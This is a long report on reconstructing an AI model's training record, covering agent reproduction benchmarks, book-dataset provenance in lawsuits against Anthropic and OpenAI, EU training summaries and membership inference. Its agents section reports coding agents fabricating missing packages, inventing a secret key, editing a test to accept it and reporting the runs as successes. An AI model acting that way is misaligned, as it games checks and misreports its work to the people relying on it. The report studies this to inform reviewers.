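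AI agents, models that can run commands by themselves, can now do much of this work without a person. *CORE-Bench* (2024) tests whether they can reproduce results from published papers using the original code and data. The best agent solved 60% of the tasks at the easiest level. At the hardest level, where the agent isn't told how to run the code, the best score was 19%, according to *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues, 2026). GPT-5 still scored only 26.7% at that level in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025).

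That problem is now largely solved. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, June 2026) reports results on a corrected version of the hardest level. An agent built on Claude Opus 4.6 solved all 39 tasks, and the next four agents each solved 97.4%. In Alizadeh and colleagues' study of 221 tasks from 54 social science papers, the coding agent Claude Code got 93.4% right and its rival Codex got 62.1%, so the choice of agent still mattered a lot.

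A developer with a disorderly archive shouldn't expect scores this high, because the tasks in both benchmarks came almost entirely from code and data that people had already checked and found to work. The scores do show that missing packages, wrong file locations and outdated versions, which caused most of the notebooks to fail, are no longer much of a barrier for a good agent. Nadgir and colleagues also ran a small trial on 20 papers that they hadn't screened in this way. Agents finished 19 of 25 sessions with no help, and people working without an agent took about twice as long. The team had no independent record of the right answers, so the trial measured speed but not accuracy.

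Rebuilding from a description is still much harder. PaperBench, a 2025 benchmark, asks agents to reconstruct papers from a leading machine learning conference from scratch. *NatureBench* (2026) notes that its grading criteria draw on advice from the papers' authors. The best agent originally scored 27% on PaperBench, against 41% for human experts under comparable conditions, according to Alizadeh and colleagues. In October 2026, *PAPERBENCHX* (Wu, Tu and colleagues) extended the idea beyond machine learning, with 93 tasks in fields such as antenna design, chemistry and robotics. The best agent, running on GPT-6 Astra, fully reproduced 13 of them, meaning it earned more than 90% of the available marks on each. For 71 of the tasks, no agent achieved a full reproduction, although a human expert had completed every one beforehand.

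Those tasks involve specialised scientific software, and agents may well do better at rebuilding machine learning work. But the gap between 13 in 93 and 39 in 39 is wide enough to help anyone deciding what to keep. An agent will probably get the original code and data running if it has them, but it probably won't recreate the whole result from a good description alone.

Agents also bring a new danger because they may hide that something is missing, whereas an old notebook that fails produces a visible error. Matter (2026), in *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents*, built small software projects that each needed a package the agent had no legitimate way to get, then asked agents to make them run. With one system, the agent wrote a fake package in all 16 runs that had no rule against it, and in 15 of 24 runs with an explicit ban. In a modified version of a real project, the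 agent couldn't find a secret key that a test depended on, so it invented one and edited the test to accept it. The systems mostly reported these runs as successes.

Better instructions help. In a simpler system that Matter built, none of 16 runs cheated once the agent had a direct rule and a clear way to stop and report the problem. Showing an agent the expected answer makes things worse. Alizadeh and colleagues included ten tasks that were impossible because data or code was missing, and Claude Code recognised that all of them were impossible. When it was also given the published paper, it recognised only 63.3%, apparently because it tended to copy the printed number. If Tamarisk gives an agent its archive and the launch document and asks it to recover the 94% refusal rate, the agent may return a working test that nobody ran in 2025.

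### What a successful reproduction proves

Even an honest, successful attempt to rebuild missing records shows only that a certain process could have produced the result, but Tamarisk's regulator wants to know which process actually produced it.

This limit applies to all three tasks. A folder of training data found in storage could be the data the team used, or a copy that someone cleaned a month later. Old code that runs and gives a plausible score could be a version the team had already abandoned. Work rebuilt from a description can even differ visibly from the original. More than once, Raff's new code performed better than the original code, so the two must have differed in some respect, though both followed the same paper. Tamarisk's remaining engineer might retrain the model with a reward that gives users' ratings a weight of 30% and get similar behaviour, but a weight of 25% and a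 longer run might have produced it too.

A developer could answer that an exact match is different, because two processes rarely agree to the last digit by accident. This is a good reply, but its strength depends on how much there is to match. In terms of probability:

odds after the match = odds before × (chance of a match if the account is true ÷ chance of a match if it is false)

If, for illustration, any wrong version of the test were equally likely to give each whole-number score from 90% to 98%, it would have a one in nine chance of matching the 94% figure by luck. If the true version always gives 94%, a match multiplies the odds that the tested version is the true one by nine, which would take a reviewer from even odds to 90% confidence.

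Now suppose the engineer knows the target, tries ten versions, and reports only one that fits. Even if all ten are wrong, the chance that at least one gives 94% is about 69%. The match therefore multiplies the odds by only about 1.4, raising the reviewer's confidence from 50% to 59%. The report would look the same as it would after a single attempt, so a reviewer should ask how many attempts there were and, if possible, have the work done by someone who doesn't know the target.

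If replaying the whole training run produced a file of billions of weights with the same hash as the released model, chance would not be a plausible explanation. The match would also show whether the patients' forum was in the training data, since adding or removing its posts would almost certainly change some of the weights. I would trust such a match over any memo. But it requires all the original data in the original order, and small rounding differences between chips are enough to prevent a match unless engineers designed the run to be repeatable. Only about one notebook in twenty gave identical results, and notebooks are far simpler than training runs.

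Exact agreement can also come from copying. Nadgir and colleagues found that 20 of the original benchmark's tasks allowed shortcuts, such as reading the answer from a file left behind by an earlier run. To rule this out, Wu and colleagues delete every output the agent produced, rerun its code in a clean environment without network access, and grade only what the second run generates. A correct answer can also come from different software. In one run that Nadgir and colleagues describe, an agent couldn't install a required package, wrote a small substitute containing the one component it needed, and got the right number. That was reasonable engineering, but anyone who took the repaired program for the original would be wrong about what the researchers had used.

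Even a perfect replay leaves out whatever had no effect on the output. It can't show that the team trained and discarded four other models or that an engineer objected. It also can't show who approved the reward change in April 2025, a question the regulator asked directly.

A failed reproduction is hard to interpret too. Of the biomedical notebooks that ran to the end, 324 gave results that differed from the originals. Random numbers or a newer version of a package can cause such differences without any error or dishonesty by the author. Raff rarely suspected that a paper's results were false, even after failing to reproduce them. Still, reproduction is better at exposing a false account than at confirming a true one, because a failure is informative when the conditions are close to the original and the result is far from it. If Tamarisk ran its documented test on the released weights twenty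 times and never got above 80%, the regulator could conclude that the launch document's account of the 94% was wrong or left something out.

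## Can a developer still show what data a model was trained on?

Tamarisk's regulator wants to know whether the model was trained on posts from a certain patients' forum. Replaying the training run would be pointless, because anyone who had all the original data could search it for the forum's address. The question is harder to answer when some of the data or records are missing. A developer may still have the data files, a list of their contents, evidence of where they came from, or proof that a particular training run read them, without having all four.

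The best-documented attempts to recover evidence of training data concern books. Authors have sued several AI companies, including Meta, over the use of their books, and lawsuits bring out internal files that outsiders otherwise never see. Books also have titles, authors and catalogue numbers, which make a collection of them easier to reconstruct than a crawl of ordinary web pages, so results for web text would probably be worse.

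### BookCorpus, documented six years late

BookCorpus is a collection of free, self-published ebooks that researchers at the University of Toronto and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology copied from the website Smashwords before December 2015. They needed it for a system that matched film scenes to passages in novels. Other developers later used it to train more than thirty language models, including Google's BERT and OpenAI's early GPT models, although its creators had described it in only a short paragraph and six summary statistics.

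Bandy and Vincent (2021), in *Addressing "Documentation Debt" in Machine Learning Research*, set out to write the missing documentation for BookCorpus by working through a datasheet, a standard questionnaire about why a dataset exists, what it contains, and how people collected and cleaned it. By then the creators had stopped distributing BookCorpus and, on their web page, told visitors to collect their own version from Smashwords. Bandy and Vincent got the files anyway through a security hole in the same website, which they reported to the creators.

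Bandy and Vincent first had to establish that these files were the original dataset. Two large files, with one sentence per line, together contained 984,846,357 words and 74,004,228 sentences. These figures are exactly the ones the creators had published, and they are too long to match by chance. A separate folder of individual books matched less well. It held the correct number of books, 11,038, once Bandy and Vincent set aside two files that each combined a whole genre. But the books contained only 812 million words, about 173 million fewer than the sentence files. Empty files probably explain part of the gap, and there was no way to find the other causes. The genre counts also differ, with 823 science fiction books in the folder and 786 reported by the creators.

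Bandy and Vincent used the files to make counts that nobody had reported before. For six years, people who cited BookCorpus had repeated the figure of 11,038 books, which anyone with the files could have corrected. The collection contained only 7,185 different books, some of them in as many as five copies, so about 35% of it was repetition. Another 98 files were empty. The creators had said they took only books of more than 20,000 words, but 655 files were shorter than that, which suggests that many had lost part of their text. One sentence forbidding redistribution of the book appeared 111 times.

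The questions about people and procedure were much harder to answer. Bandy and Vincent answered "Unknown" to who collected the data, how those people were paid, when they collected it, and whether anyone had saved the raw text before cleaning it. They could say only that an ethics review had probably not happened. The original collection program is no longer available, and there is no description of the cleaning, although traces of it remain in the text, such as contractions split into two words. This fits Winecoff and Bogen's conclusion that nobody can deduce the process behind a system from its components.

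Going back to Smashwords would not have filled the gaps. By April 2021, at least 406 of the books were no longer free. BookCorpusOpen, a volunteer's 2020 remake of the collection, is 13.3% science fiction, compared with 7.5% in the original. Websites change, so a note that names only the website isn't enough to recover the dataset.

It is also uncertain whether any particular model was trained on these exact files. Bandy and Vincent couldn't tell which version of BookCorpus they had, or whether Google had trained BERT on that version. Some of the empty files might be books that the creators removed after other researchers had downloaded them. Researchers know that BERT was trained on BookCorpus, but they can only infer that it was probably trained on any given book in these folders.

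### The list of books in *Bartz v. Anthropic*

In August 2024 three writers sued Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, for copying their books without permission. They wanted to sue on behalf of everyone in the same position, but Anthropic objected that it would be too hard to identify millions of books and their owners. Judge William Alsup had to decide whether the evidence was good enough, and his *Order on Class Certification* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) explains in unusual detail how to turn a store of files into a list of works.

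Anthropic had collected the books from three pirate libraries, which distribute books without permission. A co-founder downloaded 196,640 books from a set called Books3 in early 2021, and about five million files from Library Genesis, known as LibGen, that June. In July 2022 the company added about two million from the Pirate Library Mirror, bringing the total to over seven million copies. Anthropic intended to keep them "forever", so it still had the files, but nobody had a reliable list of the works in them and the owner of each.

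Much of the material for such a list was already on Anthropic's computers. While the LibGen books were downloading, the co-founder separately downloaded LibGen's catalogue, a table with one row per book. The columns included title, author, publisher, year, ISBN and an MD5 hash of the file. Anyone with access to Anthropic's stored files can compute a file's MD5 hash and look up the row with the same value. A match shows that the catalogue entry belongs to that file, but not that LibGen recorded the right title.

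The plaintiffs' expert, Ben Zhao, proposed identifying doubtful files by comparing their text. Zhao's program splits a known copy of a book into sentences, discards those under ten words and hashes each of the rest. It does the same to the unknown file and looks for matches. Matches spread throughout the file indicate the same book, while a cluster in one place suggests a different book that quotes it. A person checks unclear cases. Unlike a hash of the whole file, this method can match copies of a book in different file formats.

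The next step uses the ISBN, which has identified individual editions since 1970, or the ASIN, the Amazon product number that some self-published ebooks have instead. Either number can be used to identify the edition and then find its US Copyright Office registration, which names the author and the claimant.

Duplicates also have to be removed, because the law allows only one award per work, however many copies a defendant makes. Anthropic's engineers had tried to avoid duplicates by comparing the two big libraries and taking from the second only what the first lacked. Yet Andrea Bartz's novel *The Lost Night* turned up in both, perhaps because two files of the same novel can differ in format or edition.

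| Step | Evidence | Why a copy could drop out |
|---|---|---|
| Match the file to a catalogue entry | MD5 hash, or sentence hashes | Empty or unidentifiable file (missing evidence) |
| Identify the edition | ISBN or ASIN | The book never had one (class definition), or the catalogue lacks it (missing evidence) |
| Merge copies of the same work | Title, author, identifiers | One award per work (legal rule) |
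| Find the registration | Copyright Office records | No registration, or a late one (class definition) |

Alsup gave the plaintiffs until 1 September 2025 to file their list. By early September Anthropic had agreed to settle for $1.5 billion. The final list contained 482,460 works, less than 7% of the number of copies.

Most of the drop has little to do with lost evidence, though the rate of recovery looks terrible. When Anthropic's lawyers estimated the possible damages, they assumed five million different works, so duplicates account for about two million copies. Catalogue errors can't explain many of the remaining 4.5 million or so works. Anthropic's expert, Mohit Iyyer, went through 13,733 complaints that LibGen users had posted over several years, roughly one for every 400 books, and pointed to ten files out of five million that contained no book. Users don't report every mistake, so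 the true error rate is presumably higher, but even a rate of 5% would remove only about 250,000 works.

The class definition must have excluded nearly all the rest, though this is an inference because no public count shows how many works each condition removed. The class covered only books that had an ISBN or ASIN and were registered with the US Copyright Office within five years of publication. They also had to be registered either before Anthropic's download or within three months of publication. Registration is voluntary, and many foreign and self-published books are never registered. The ISBN condition also depended on the catalogue records. Alsup limited the class to books with complete information, so a book could be excluded because it never had an ISBN or because its catalogue entry was blank.

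Books3 shows how much depended on the catalogue. Anthropic still had these files, and there were far fewer of them, but they had no catalogue, and each book was labelled only by its file name. Some names gave a title and an author, but others were private shorthand such as "math". Another 1,284 files were empty, and about 3,750 were incomplete. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California refused to certify a class for Books3 because the plaintiffs had shown no practical way to identify the titles and authors. Iyyer had identified individual books by reading them, so the files did contain the information, but reading nearly 200,000 of them was too much work in 2025. A current AI model could probably do it cheaply, and the answer might then be different.

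The works list proves that Anthropic downloaded these books, but not that it trained a model on any of them. Proof of training wasn't needed, because Alsup had already held the company liable for the pirated copies "regardless of whether they were used for training". Anthropic selected categories of books from its store and copied them again for training. Its models got worse after it stopped using pirated copies, so it had certainly trained on some of these books. Nobody in the case had to work out which books each version of Claude was trained on.

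Anthropic identified books to remove duplicates, decide what to buy, and stop its models from reciting copyrighted text, not to create evidence for a court. An employee swore that the company had never used the LibGen catalogue to identify specific books, and Alsup left a jury to weigh that statement. The plaintiffs could use the catalogue whether or not anyone at Anthropic had relied on it, because the hashes tie it to the files.

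### OpenAI's missing book datasets

Authors and newspapers are suing OpenAI in New York, where one federal court is handling the cases together. The authors' case concerns files that no longer exist. Most of the public detail comes from the plaintiffs' filings, which give one side's account and are heavily redacted.

In its 2020 paper on GPT-3, OpenAI named two collections of books in the training data, Books1 and Books2, and said only that they came from the internet. The names did little to help outsiders identify the collections. Bandy and Vincent list "Books1" among the names people used for BookCorpusOpen, a collection of free ebooks from Smashwords. According to the *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to OpenAI's Objection to Discovery Order* (2025), filed by authors suing OpenAI, the company's Books1 and Books2 consisted entirely of pirated books from LibGen, and staff called them LibGen1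 and LibGen2.

The authors asked for copies soon after they sued. In March 2024 OpenAI replied that it had deleted both datasets in 2022 "due to their non-use". The authors allege that the datasets were still in use, and that OpenAI deleted everything else it had taken from LibGen at the same time. In an order quoted by LegalReader, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang noted that the two datasets are the only training datasets OpenAI says it has ever deleted.

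The reason for the deletion matters in American courts. A company must keep records once it knows, or should know, that they may be relevant to a lawsuit. OpenAI deleted the datasets about a year before the first copyright suits. If it was clearing out files it no longer needed, it may have broken no duty, but if it expected to be sued and wanted the files gone, the court could tell the jury to presume that the files would have hurt its case.

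When the authors asked a company witness in January 2025 about the reason for the deletion, OpenAI refused to let the witness answer. It said the reasons were privileged, meaning that they involved confidential legal advice. The authors count at least five inconsistent positions on this over twenty months, during which OpenAI also tried to withdraw the letters in which it had mentioned non-use. Wang ruled in November 2025 that OpenAI had lost the privilege, partly because it had given one convenient reason and then blocked questions about it. She ordered the company to hand over its 2022 messages with in-house lawyers about the deletion. Hershberger (2025) reported in *OpenAI Must Share Communications, Testify on Pirated Datasets* that these messages might decide the authors' case. Wang declined to also apply the exception to privilege for legal advice that furthers a crime or fraud. OpenAI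 asked the district judge, Sidney Stein, to overturn the order, arguing that it had consistently treated all its reasons as privileged.

Deleting the files didn't remove the evidence of where they came from. The plaintiffs' *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2026) dates the first LibGen download to October and November 2018 and describes a later round by two other employees. The plaintiffs allege that staff knew the site was illegal and that OpenAI changed the datasets' names in the GPT-3 paper to hide this. They also say that OpenAI and its partner Microsoft don't dispute copying the plaintiffs' books, 194 of which the motion covers, but defend the copying as fair use, which allows some uses without permission. If that is right, the plaintiffs can prove copying without the lost files.

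Even with the concession, an outsider can't check exactly which other books were in Books1 unless another copy turns up. The authors also say that many versions existed, and that OpenAI trained GPT-3 on one and GPT-3.5 on another. If so, even a full list of one version's contents wouldn't establish what a particular model was trained on.

OpenAI's experience so far doesn't suggest that it is safer to delete training data before anyone sues. The deletion hasn't ended the authors' case, and it has exposed the company to an order to disclose its lawyers' messages. But the authors had announced a separate motion about the destroyed book data, and how much the deletion ultimately harms OpenAI will depend on decisions like that one. Other companies could still draw the bad lesson that early deletion is safer, because Anthropic kept its files and catalogues, and the plaintiffs relied on them in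 the case that ended in a $1.5 billion settlement.

### Erased searches and disputed search tools

The newspapers are arguing over training data that OpenAI still has. In 2024, OpenAI let the newspapers' experts search the data on its own equipment in a secure room in San Francisco. That November, the newspapers told the court that OpenAI engineers had erased programs and search results the experts had stored on one of the machines. OpenAI recovered much of this material, but without the original file names and folders, and the newspapers said they could not use it to determine where their articles had been used to build the models.

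OpenAI gives a different account in *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*. It says that a setup change requested by the Times wiped the folder structure on a temporary drive that the experts shouldn't have been using for storage. It also says that no actual data was lost and that the experts only had to rerun their searches.

Both sides therefore agree that the folder structure disappeared, which was valuable to the newspapers. A passage that matches an article is weak evidence about a particular model unless someone knows which dataset the passage came from, and the folders and file names presumably recorded that. In this case the experts could repeat the work because the underlying training data still existed. If a developer lost the folder structure of its only copy, a new search would find the same text but wouldn't show which dataset it belonged to.

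In July 2026 the newspapers asked the court to punish OpenAI for how it had handled their requests for evidence. OpenAI had told the court in September 2024 that it did "not currently have tools to search [the training datasets] efficiently". In the *News Plaintiffs’ Motion for Sanctions Against OpenAI* (2026), the newspapers allege that this was untrue, citing April 2026 testimony by the employee OpenAI had chosen to speak for it. They say that a project called Giraffe had already built tools to search the training data for their articles, and that OpenAI had run such searches. Most of the testimony is redacted in the public version, so outsiders can't judge how well it supports the allegation. OpenAI had told the newspapers in early 2025 that the Giraffe tool they had identified didn't do what they were asking for.

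Keeping the files isn't enough to show what a model was trained on. A training dataset can run to trillions of words, and without a way to search it, a developer may be unable to tell a reviewer quickly whether it includes a given newspaper or forum. If the developer has already built a search tool, perhaps to stop its model from reciting articles, it may be able to answer without much new work. An external reviewer should therefore ask what search tools the developer has, as well as what data it kept.

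The same motion covers ChatGPT's output logs, the stored conversations with users. The newspapers allege that OpenAI deleted billions of these conversations after the first lawsuit, and kept deleting them after Wang ordered it in May 2025 to preserve them. They say OpenAI had to replace about a million conversations in an agreed sample of 20 million because it had since deleted them. OpenAI also told them that it had no documentation explaining all the fields in its conversation logs, which made the logs hard to interpret. Logs are also weaker evidence of training than the datasets themselves. ChatGPT can look up an article on the web while it answers, so a conversation that quotes the article doesn't prove that the model was trained on it.

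OpenAI denies the allegations. Its spokesperson Drew Pusateri called them "blatantly false" and accused the newspapers of trying to invade users' privacy, according to the Associated Press' *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (2026). In its formal reply that August, OpenAI argued that the newspapers were trying to "rewrite history" and avoid having to prove their case, according to MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets’ sanctions motion seeks to ‘rewrite history’* (2026). It also said they had based their sanctions request on routine practices in a hard-fought case, according to Mealey's *OpenAI Defends Actions Against News Plaintiffs’ Discovery Sanctions Motion* (2026).

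Wang has criticised OpenAI on narrower points. She found that its witness was poorly prepared for an earlier session and called a first version of the 20 million conversations unusable because the company had blacked out so much. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that in March 2026 she ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million logs but put off deciding an earlier request for sanctions. After the July motion, she told the parties to propose a timetable for written arguments, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *OpenAI faces discovery sanctions motion by New York Times* (2026). OpenAI's own list of filings and orders showed no ruling on sanctions as of 25 November 2026.

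### Training summaries under EU law

Court cases recover evidence years later, from companies that are fighting the request. The EU's public summaries of training content should avoid this for new models, because providers have to write them while the people who assembled the data are still around. For *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) searched for every summary that providers had published by January 2026, five months after the duty to publish them began for new models.

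They found four summaries, from Hugging Face, an open-model platform; the Swiss AI Initiative; SpeakLeash, a Polish open collaboration; and the company Bria AI. They also assessed a document for Microsoft's Phi-4 that resembled the official template, though Microsoft hadn't labelled it as the required summary. They found none from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI, although many large providers had released updated models since the duty began. The number of summaries has probably grown since enforcement began in August 2026.

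To measure completeness, Blankvoort and colleagues broke the template into 242 checks. They marked each answer as sufficient, partly sufficient or insufficient and gave important questions more weight. Their transparency score covers whether the information is complete, clear, consistent and correct, and their usefulness score covers whether people can find and understand it.

| Model | Transparency | Usefulness |
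|---|---|---|
| Apertus (Swiss AI Initiative) | 92.9% | 97.1% |
| Bielik v3 (SpeakLeash) | 88.0% | 71.1% |
| Bria 3.2 (Bria AI) | 87.0% | 94.7% |
| SmolLM3 (Hugging Face) | 82.5% | 86.0% |
| Phi-4 (Microsoft, not labelled as a summary) | 33.3% | 24.5% |

The four labelled summaries are fairly complete, but the Microsoft document scored only 3.7% for transparency about public datasets and zero for scraped web data. When asked whether it had used public data, Microsoft wrote that it follows all relevant laws on personal information.

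Readers can learn little from a summary that scores high. Bria AI states that it trained only on licensed data, for which the template requires little detail, so it got full marks in most sections. Hugging Face built SmolLM3 on an earlier model and gave no details of that model's data. The scores also measure only how well each document matches the template. Nobody compared the documents with the training data, so a complete summary could still be wrong.

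The five documents are too few to show how well a large commercial developer could fill in the template. Several come from open projects, whose teams are used to publishing their data sources. Google and OpenAI may have the records even though neither has published a summary. Both told the news site Euractiv in January that they were still working to understand the requirements. Even a complete summary wouldn't show which files a developer kept after filtering, or which version of a dataset went into a given training run.

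### What survives best

The table compares the book collections across the four kinds of evidence.

| Collection | Files | List of contents | Source | Use in a particular model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BookCorpus | Survive, with gaps | Rebuilt from file names | Known | BERT and others, but version uncertain |
| Anthropic's LibGen and Pirate Library Mirror books | Survive | Good, from catalogues | Known | Some used in training, but no public list by model |
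| Anthropic's Books3 | Survive | Too poor for the court | Known | No public list by model |
| OpenAI's Books1 and Books2 | Deleted in 2022 | None public | Known, from internal names and other records | GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, in different versions |

Evidence of the data's source survives best because people mention the source in many places, such as folder names, chat messages, catalogues and research papers, and a company would have to lose all of them. The files themselves survive well as long as nobody wants to delete them, but they are expensive to store and can be legally dangerous, and one decision is enough to delete them. A list of the files is small and cheap to keep, but often nobody makes one. Anthropic had a good list of its LibGen books mainly because the people who ran the pirate library had compiled it.

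The source of the data is the least informative evidence for a reviewer. It can show that a company used a pirate library or crawled a certain website, but not that it kept a given book or post after filtering. A list with hashes is much better for that, and for many purposes it would be more useful than millions of unlabelled files. Searchable files are better still, because they also allow checks that nobody thought of when making the list, such as counting duplicates.

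Proof that a particular training run used a dataset is the weakest of all. Usually only the dataset's name survives, in a research paper, and the name doesn't identify its exact contents. BookCorpus may have changed after other researchers had downloaded it, and OpenAI's book datasets existed in many versions. Proving use would require records from the run that identify the exact version of the data it read, for instance by hash. None of the public evidence about these collections includes such a record.

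Tamarisk should therefore look in its storage first. If the data files are still there, it can search them for the forum's address. If they aren't, its crawl logs may show whether its software visited the forum, and the code history should show which folder the training run read and which filters ran beforehand. The company might then be able to say that it collected the forum's posts in early 2025, but it would have to test the model itself to find out whether any of them got through the filters.

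## What can the finished model reveal about its own training?

Suppose Tamarisk's data files are gone and its crawl logs show only that its software visited the patients' forum. The released weights are then the best remaining evidence of whether any posts got through the filters. Researchers have developed ways to test for the effects of particular training data without the developer's records. Some tests require the weights, some require only the probabilities the model assigns to a text, and some use its ordinary answers. Most come from research on privacy or copyright. A regulator investigating whether one company used one forum needs to know how often a positive result would be wrong.

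### Membership inference

Pre-training raises the probability that a model assigns to the texts it trains on. A tester can therefore run a document through the model and record the probability it assigns to each token, given the tokens before it. The simplest test statistic is the average of the logarithms of these probabilities. If it is above a threshold, the tester classes the document as a member of the training data. Anyone can calculate the statistic from open weights, but commercial services often don't reveal the probabilities, so an outsider may need the developer's cooperation.

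A high score alone means little, because a model can also predict a standard legal notice or a simple sentence that it never trained on. Testers correct for this with reference models, which are similar models trained without the document. LiRA, the likelihood ratio attack that Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, uses reference models of two kinds, some trained with the document and some without:

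LiRA score = likelihood of the observed result if the model trained on the document ÷ likelihood of the result if it didn't

Carlini and colleagues also changed how researchers judge these tests. A test can have good average accuracy yet fail to identify any member with confidence, so they proposed reporting the detection rate (the share of members the test catches) at a very low false positive rate (the share of non-members it wrongly flags). Many papers also report the AUC, the chance that a random member scores higher than a random non-member. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

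To set the threshold, the tester needs documents that were certainly not in the training data but otherwise resemble the suspected members. For years, researchers were misled by using text written after the developer stopped collecting data, which can often be identified by its dates or vocabulary. A popular test set called WikiMIA used Wikipedia pages about events before 2017 as members and pages about events after 2023 as non-members. Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, sorted these pages without using any language model. They found the latest date in each text and guessed that texts with no recent date were members. At a 5% false positive rate, this caught 52.3% of the members, while the best published test caught 43.2%. A simple word-count classifier caught 94.7%.

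Das and colleagues beat the published results on all eight test sets they examined, including one whose members and non-members were scientific papers written only a month apart. Papers from March 2023 were about 25 times as likely as those from February to contain the term "GPT-4" or the formatting code of a certain conference. If Tamarisk compared forum posts from 2024 with posts from 2026, its test might similarly detect the age of the posts rather than their use in training, because patients in 2026 would be discussing new drugs and side effects.

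### Results on large language models

Without such differences between the two groups, most of the reported success disappears. According to *Excess Separability* (2026), Duan and colleagues did barely better than chance when they tested models of up to 12 billion weights on members and non-members from the same collection. In *OLMo-Detect* (2026), Shi, Xiang and colleagues matched the two groups by date, quality and vocabulary where they could, and confirmed that a word-counting classifier couldn't tell them apart. They then ran 18 tests on the OLMo 2 models, whose training data is public. The best test averaged an AUC of 0.68. When the team deliberately mismatched the groups, AUCs changed by up to 0.42.

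These tests didn't use the strongest method, LiRA, because it needs many reference models and training even one large model is expensive. *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) tested LiRA by training over 4,000 models of up to a billion weights. LiRA clearly beat chance, but its AUC stayed below 0.7 under normal training conditions. When one model trained on the same data ten times, the AUC rose from 0.573 after the first pass to 0.797 after the last.

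*From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest measurement so far. The Allen Institute for AI has published the data for OLMo 2 and the order in which training used it. Banaei and colleagues repeated a late 50-billion-token stage of this training but replaced some of the data with their own documents. They paired documents of similar type, length and difficulty, then randomly chose one from each of the 7,814 pairs to include. The model from the institute's own run, trained on the same data except for the replacements, served as a nearly ideal reference model that no real investigator would have.

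The main analysis covers 4,832 pairs in which the inserted document was new to the model and appeared in training once. In 85.4% of these pairs, the inserted document became more predictable than its partner did. Training therefore leaves a trace, but a small one compared with the natural variation between documents. At a 1% false positive rate, the standard statistic detected only 3.8% of the inserted documents, and a refined version detected 8.8%.

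Detection is easier for some types of text and for text the model saw more than once. The standard statistic, with a separate threshold for each type of text, caught 52% of the short posts from Stack Exchange question-and-answer sites, which are closer to a patients' forum than scientific papers are. The detection rate for scientific papers was 6% after one exposure, 14% after two, 41% after four and 79% after eight, although the figures for repeated exposure each rest on only about 100 pairs. After the full post-training process that turns the model into a chat assistant, 89% of the average effect remained.

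Fine-tuning data is probably easier to detect, because developers often train on a small set of examples several times. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) reports a 66.3% detection rate at 1% false positives for GPT-2 fine-tuned on Wikipedia text. GPT-2 is a small model from 2019, so the figure may not hold for current models.

### One post or the whole forum

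Tamarisk's regulator asked whether the training data included a forum, which is much easier to determine than whether it included one particular post, because small effects add up over many documents. Banaei and colleagues estimate that 13 matched pairs would give them an 80% chance of detecting that a collection was in the training data, at the usual 5% significance level. When they used only the saved checkpoint from before the training stage as their reference, they needed 87 pairs. Tamarisk has a few old checkpoints and the forum presumably has thousands of posts, so quantity shouldn't be a problem.

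Finding suitable posts for comparison would be much harder. In the same experiment, scientific papers the model had never trained on also became more predictable, because it had trained on similar papers. This side effect was almost twice as large as the effect of inclusion. When Banaei and colleagues compared 13 papers the model had never trained on with non-member posts from Stack Exchange, the test wrongly classed the papers as members more than 99.9% of the time. Adding documents doesn't help, since the same bias affects all of them. If Tamarisk had trained on other health forums, posts from this one would score high whether or not the company had used them.

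The ideal comparison group would be posts from the same forum and months that were accidentally left out of the training data. Crawl logs could identify such posts if, for example, the crawler had failed on some pages during an outage. The company would also have to check that the posts hadn't entered the training data through another dataset. A surviving log can make a test of the model much more convincing, even if the log alone isn't enough to answer the question.

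### A worked example

Suppose a regulator has 1,000 documents, of which 100 were in the training data, and a test that detects 5% of members at a 1% false positive rate. The regulator should expect 5 true hits (5% of 100) and 9 false ones (1% of 900). Only 5 of the 14 flagged documents, or 36%, would be members, and the test would miss the other 95. The result depends heavily on how many members there were to begin with:

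| Members among 1,000 documents | True hits | False hits | Share of hits that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.1 | 10 | 1% |
| 100 | 5 | 9 | 36% |
| 500 | 25 | 5 | 83% |

The test flags 5% of members and 1% of non-members, so a flag multiplies the odds that a document is a member by five. That is useful if other evidence already points the same way, but weak on its own. The absence of a flag provides almost no information, since it lowers the odds by only about 4% (95% divided by 99%).

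People outside the company usually don't know the true share of members, and research papers often assume it is half. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) found that the share of hits that are correct drops from nearly 100% to much lower levels when members are rarer and developers have taken standard steps against overfitting. The paper recommends LiRA for ranking examples by risk. Tamarisk could use such a ranking to decide which old backups to search first.

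### Whether anyone can know the false positive rate

The example took the 1% rate as given, but *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) argues that nobody can establish it for a commercial model. The rate is the chance that the model would have scored this high on this document if the developer had trained it without the document. Measuring it would require retraining the model, probably many times, with everything else unchanged. Outsiders don't know what else was in the data, and the retraining would be enormously expensive.

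The false positive rate for a document is how often it would score high if it had not been in the training data. Testers usually measure how often the model gives high scores to other documents instead, and the two rates can differ. Zhang and colleagues imagine a document that would score high half the time without being in the training data, depending on chance events during training, while every comparison document always scores low. The comparison would suggest a false positive rate of zero, when the true rate is 50%.

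Comparing a published text with its author's unpublished drafts doesn't solve the problem either, because other web pages repeat details from the published version. Suppose J. K. Rowling had picked the name Harry Potter at random from a list that also included Leo Osborne. A model trained on fan pages and reviews, but not on the books, would still assign a higher probability to the version with Harry Potter. *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks* (Rezaei and Liu, 2022) found a related weakness in that tests often flag data that wasn't used in training but closely resembles data that was. The paper describes an auditor who presents a positive result to a judge, and a defendant who discredits it by showing how often the test wrongly flags such data.

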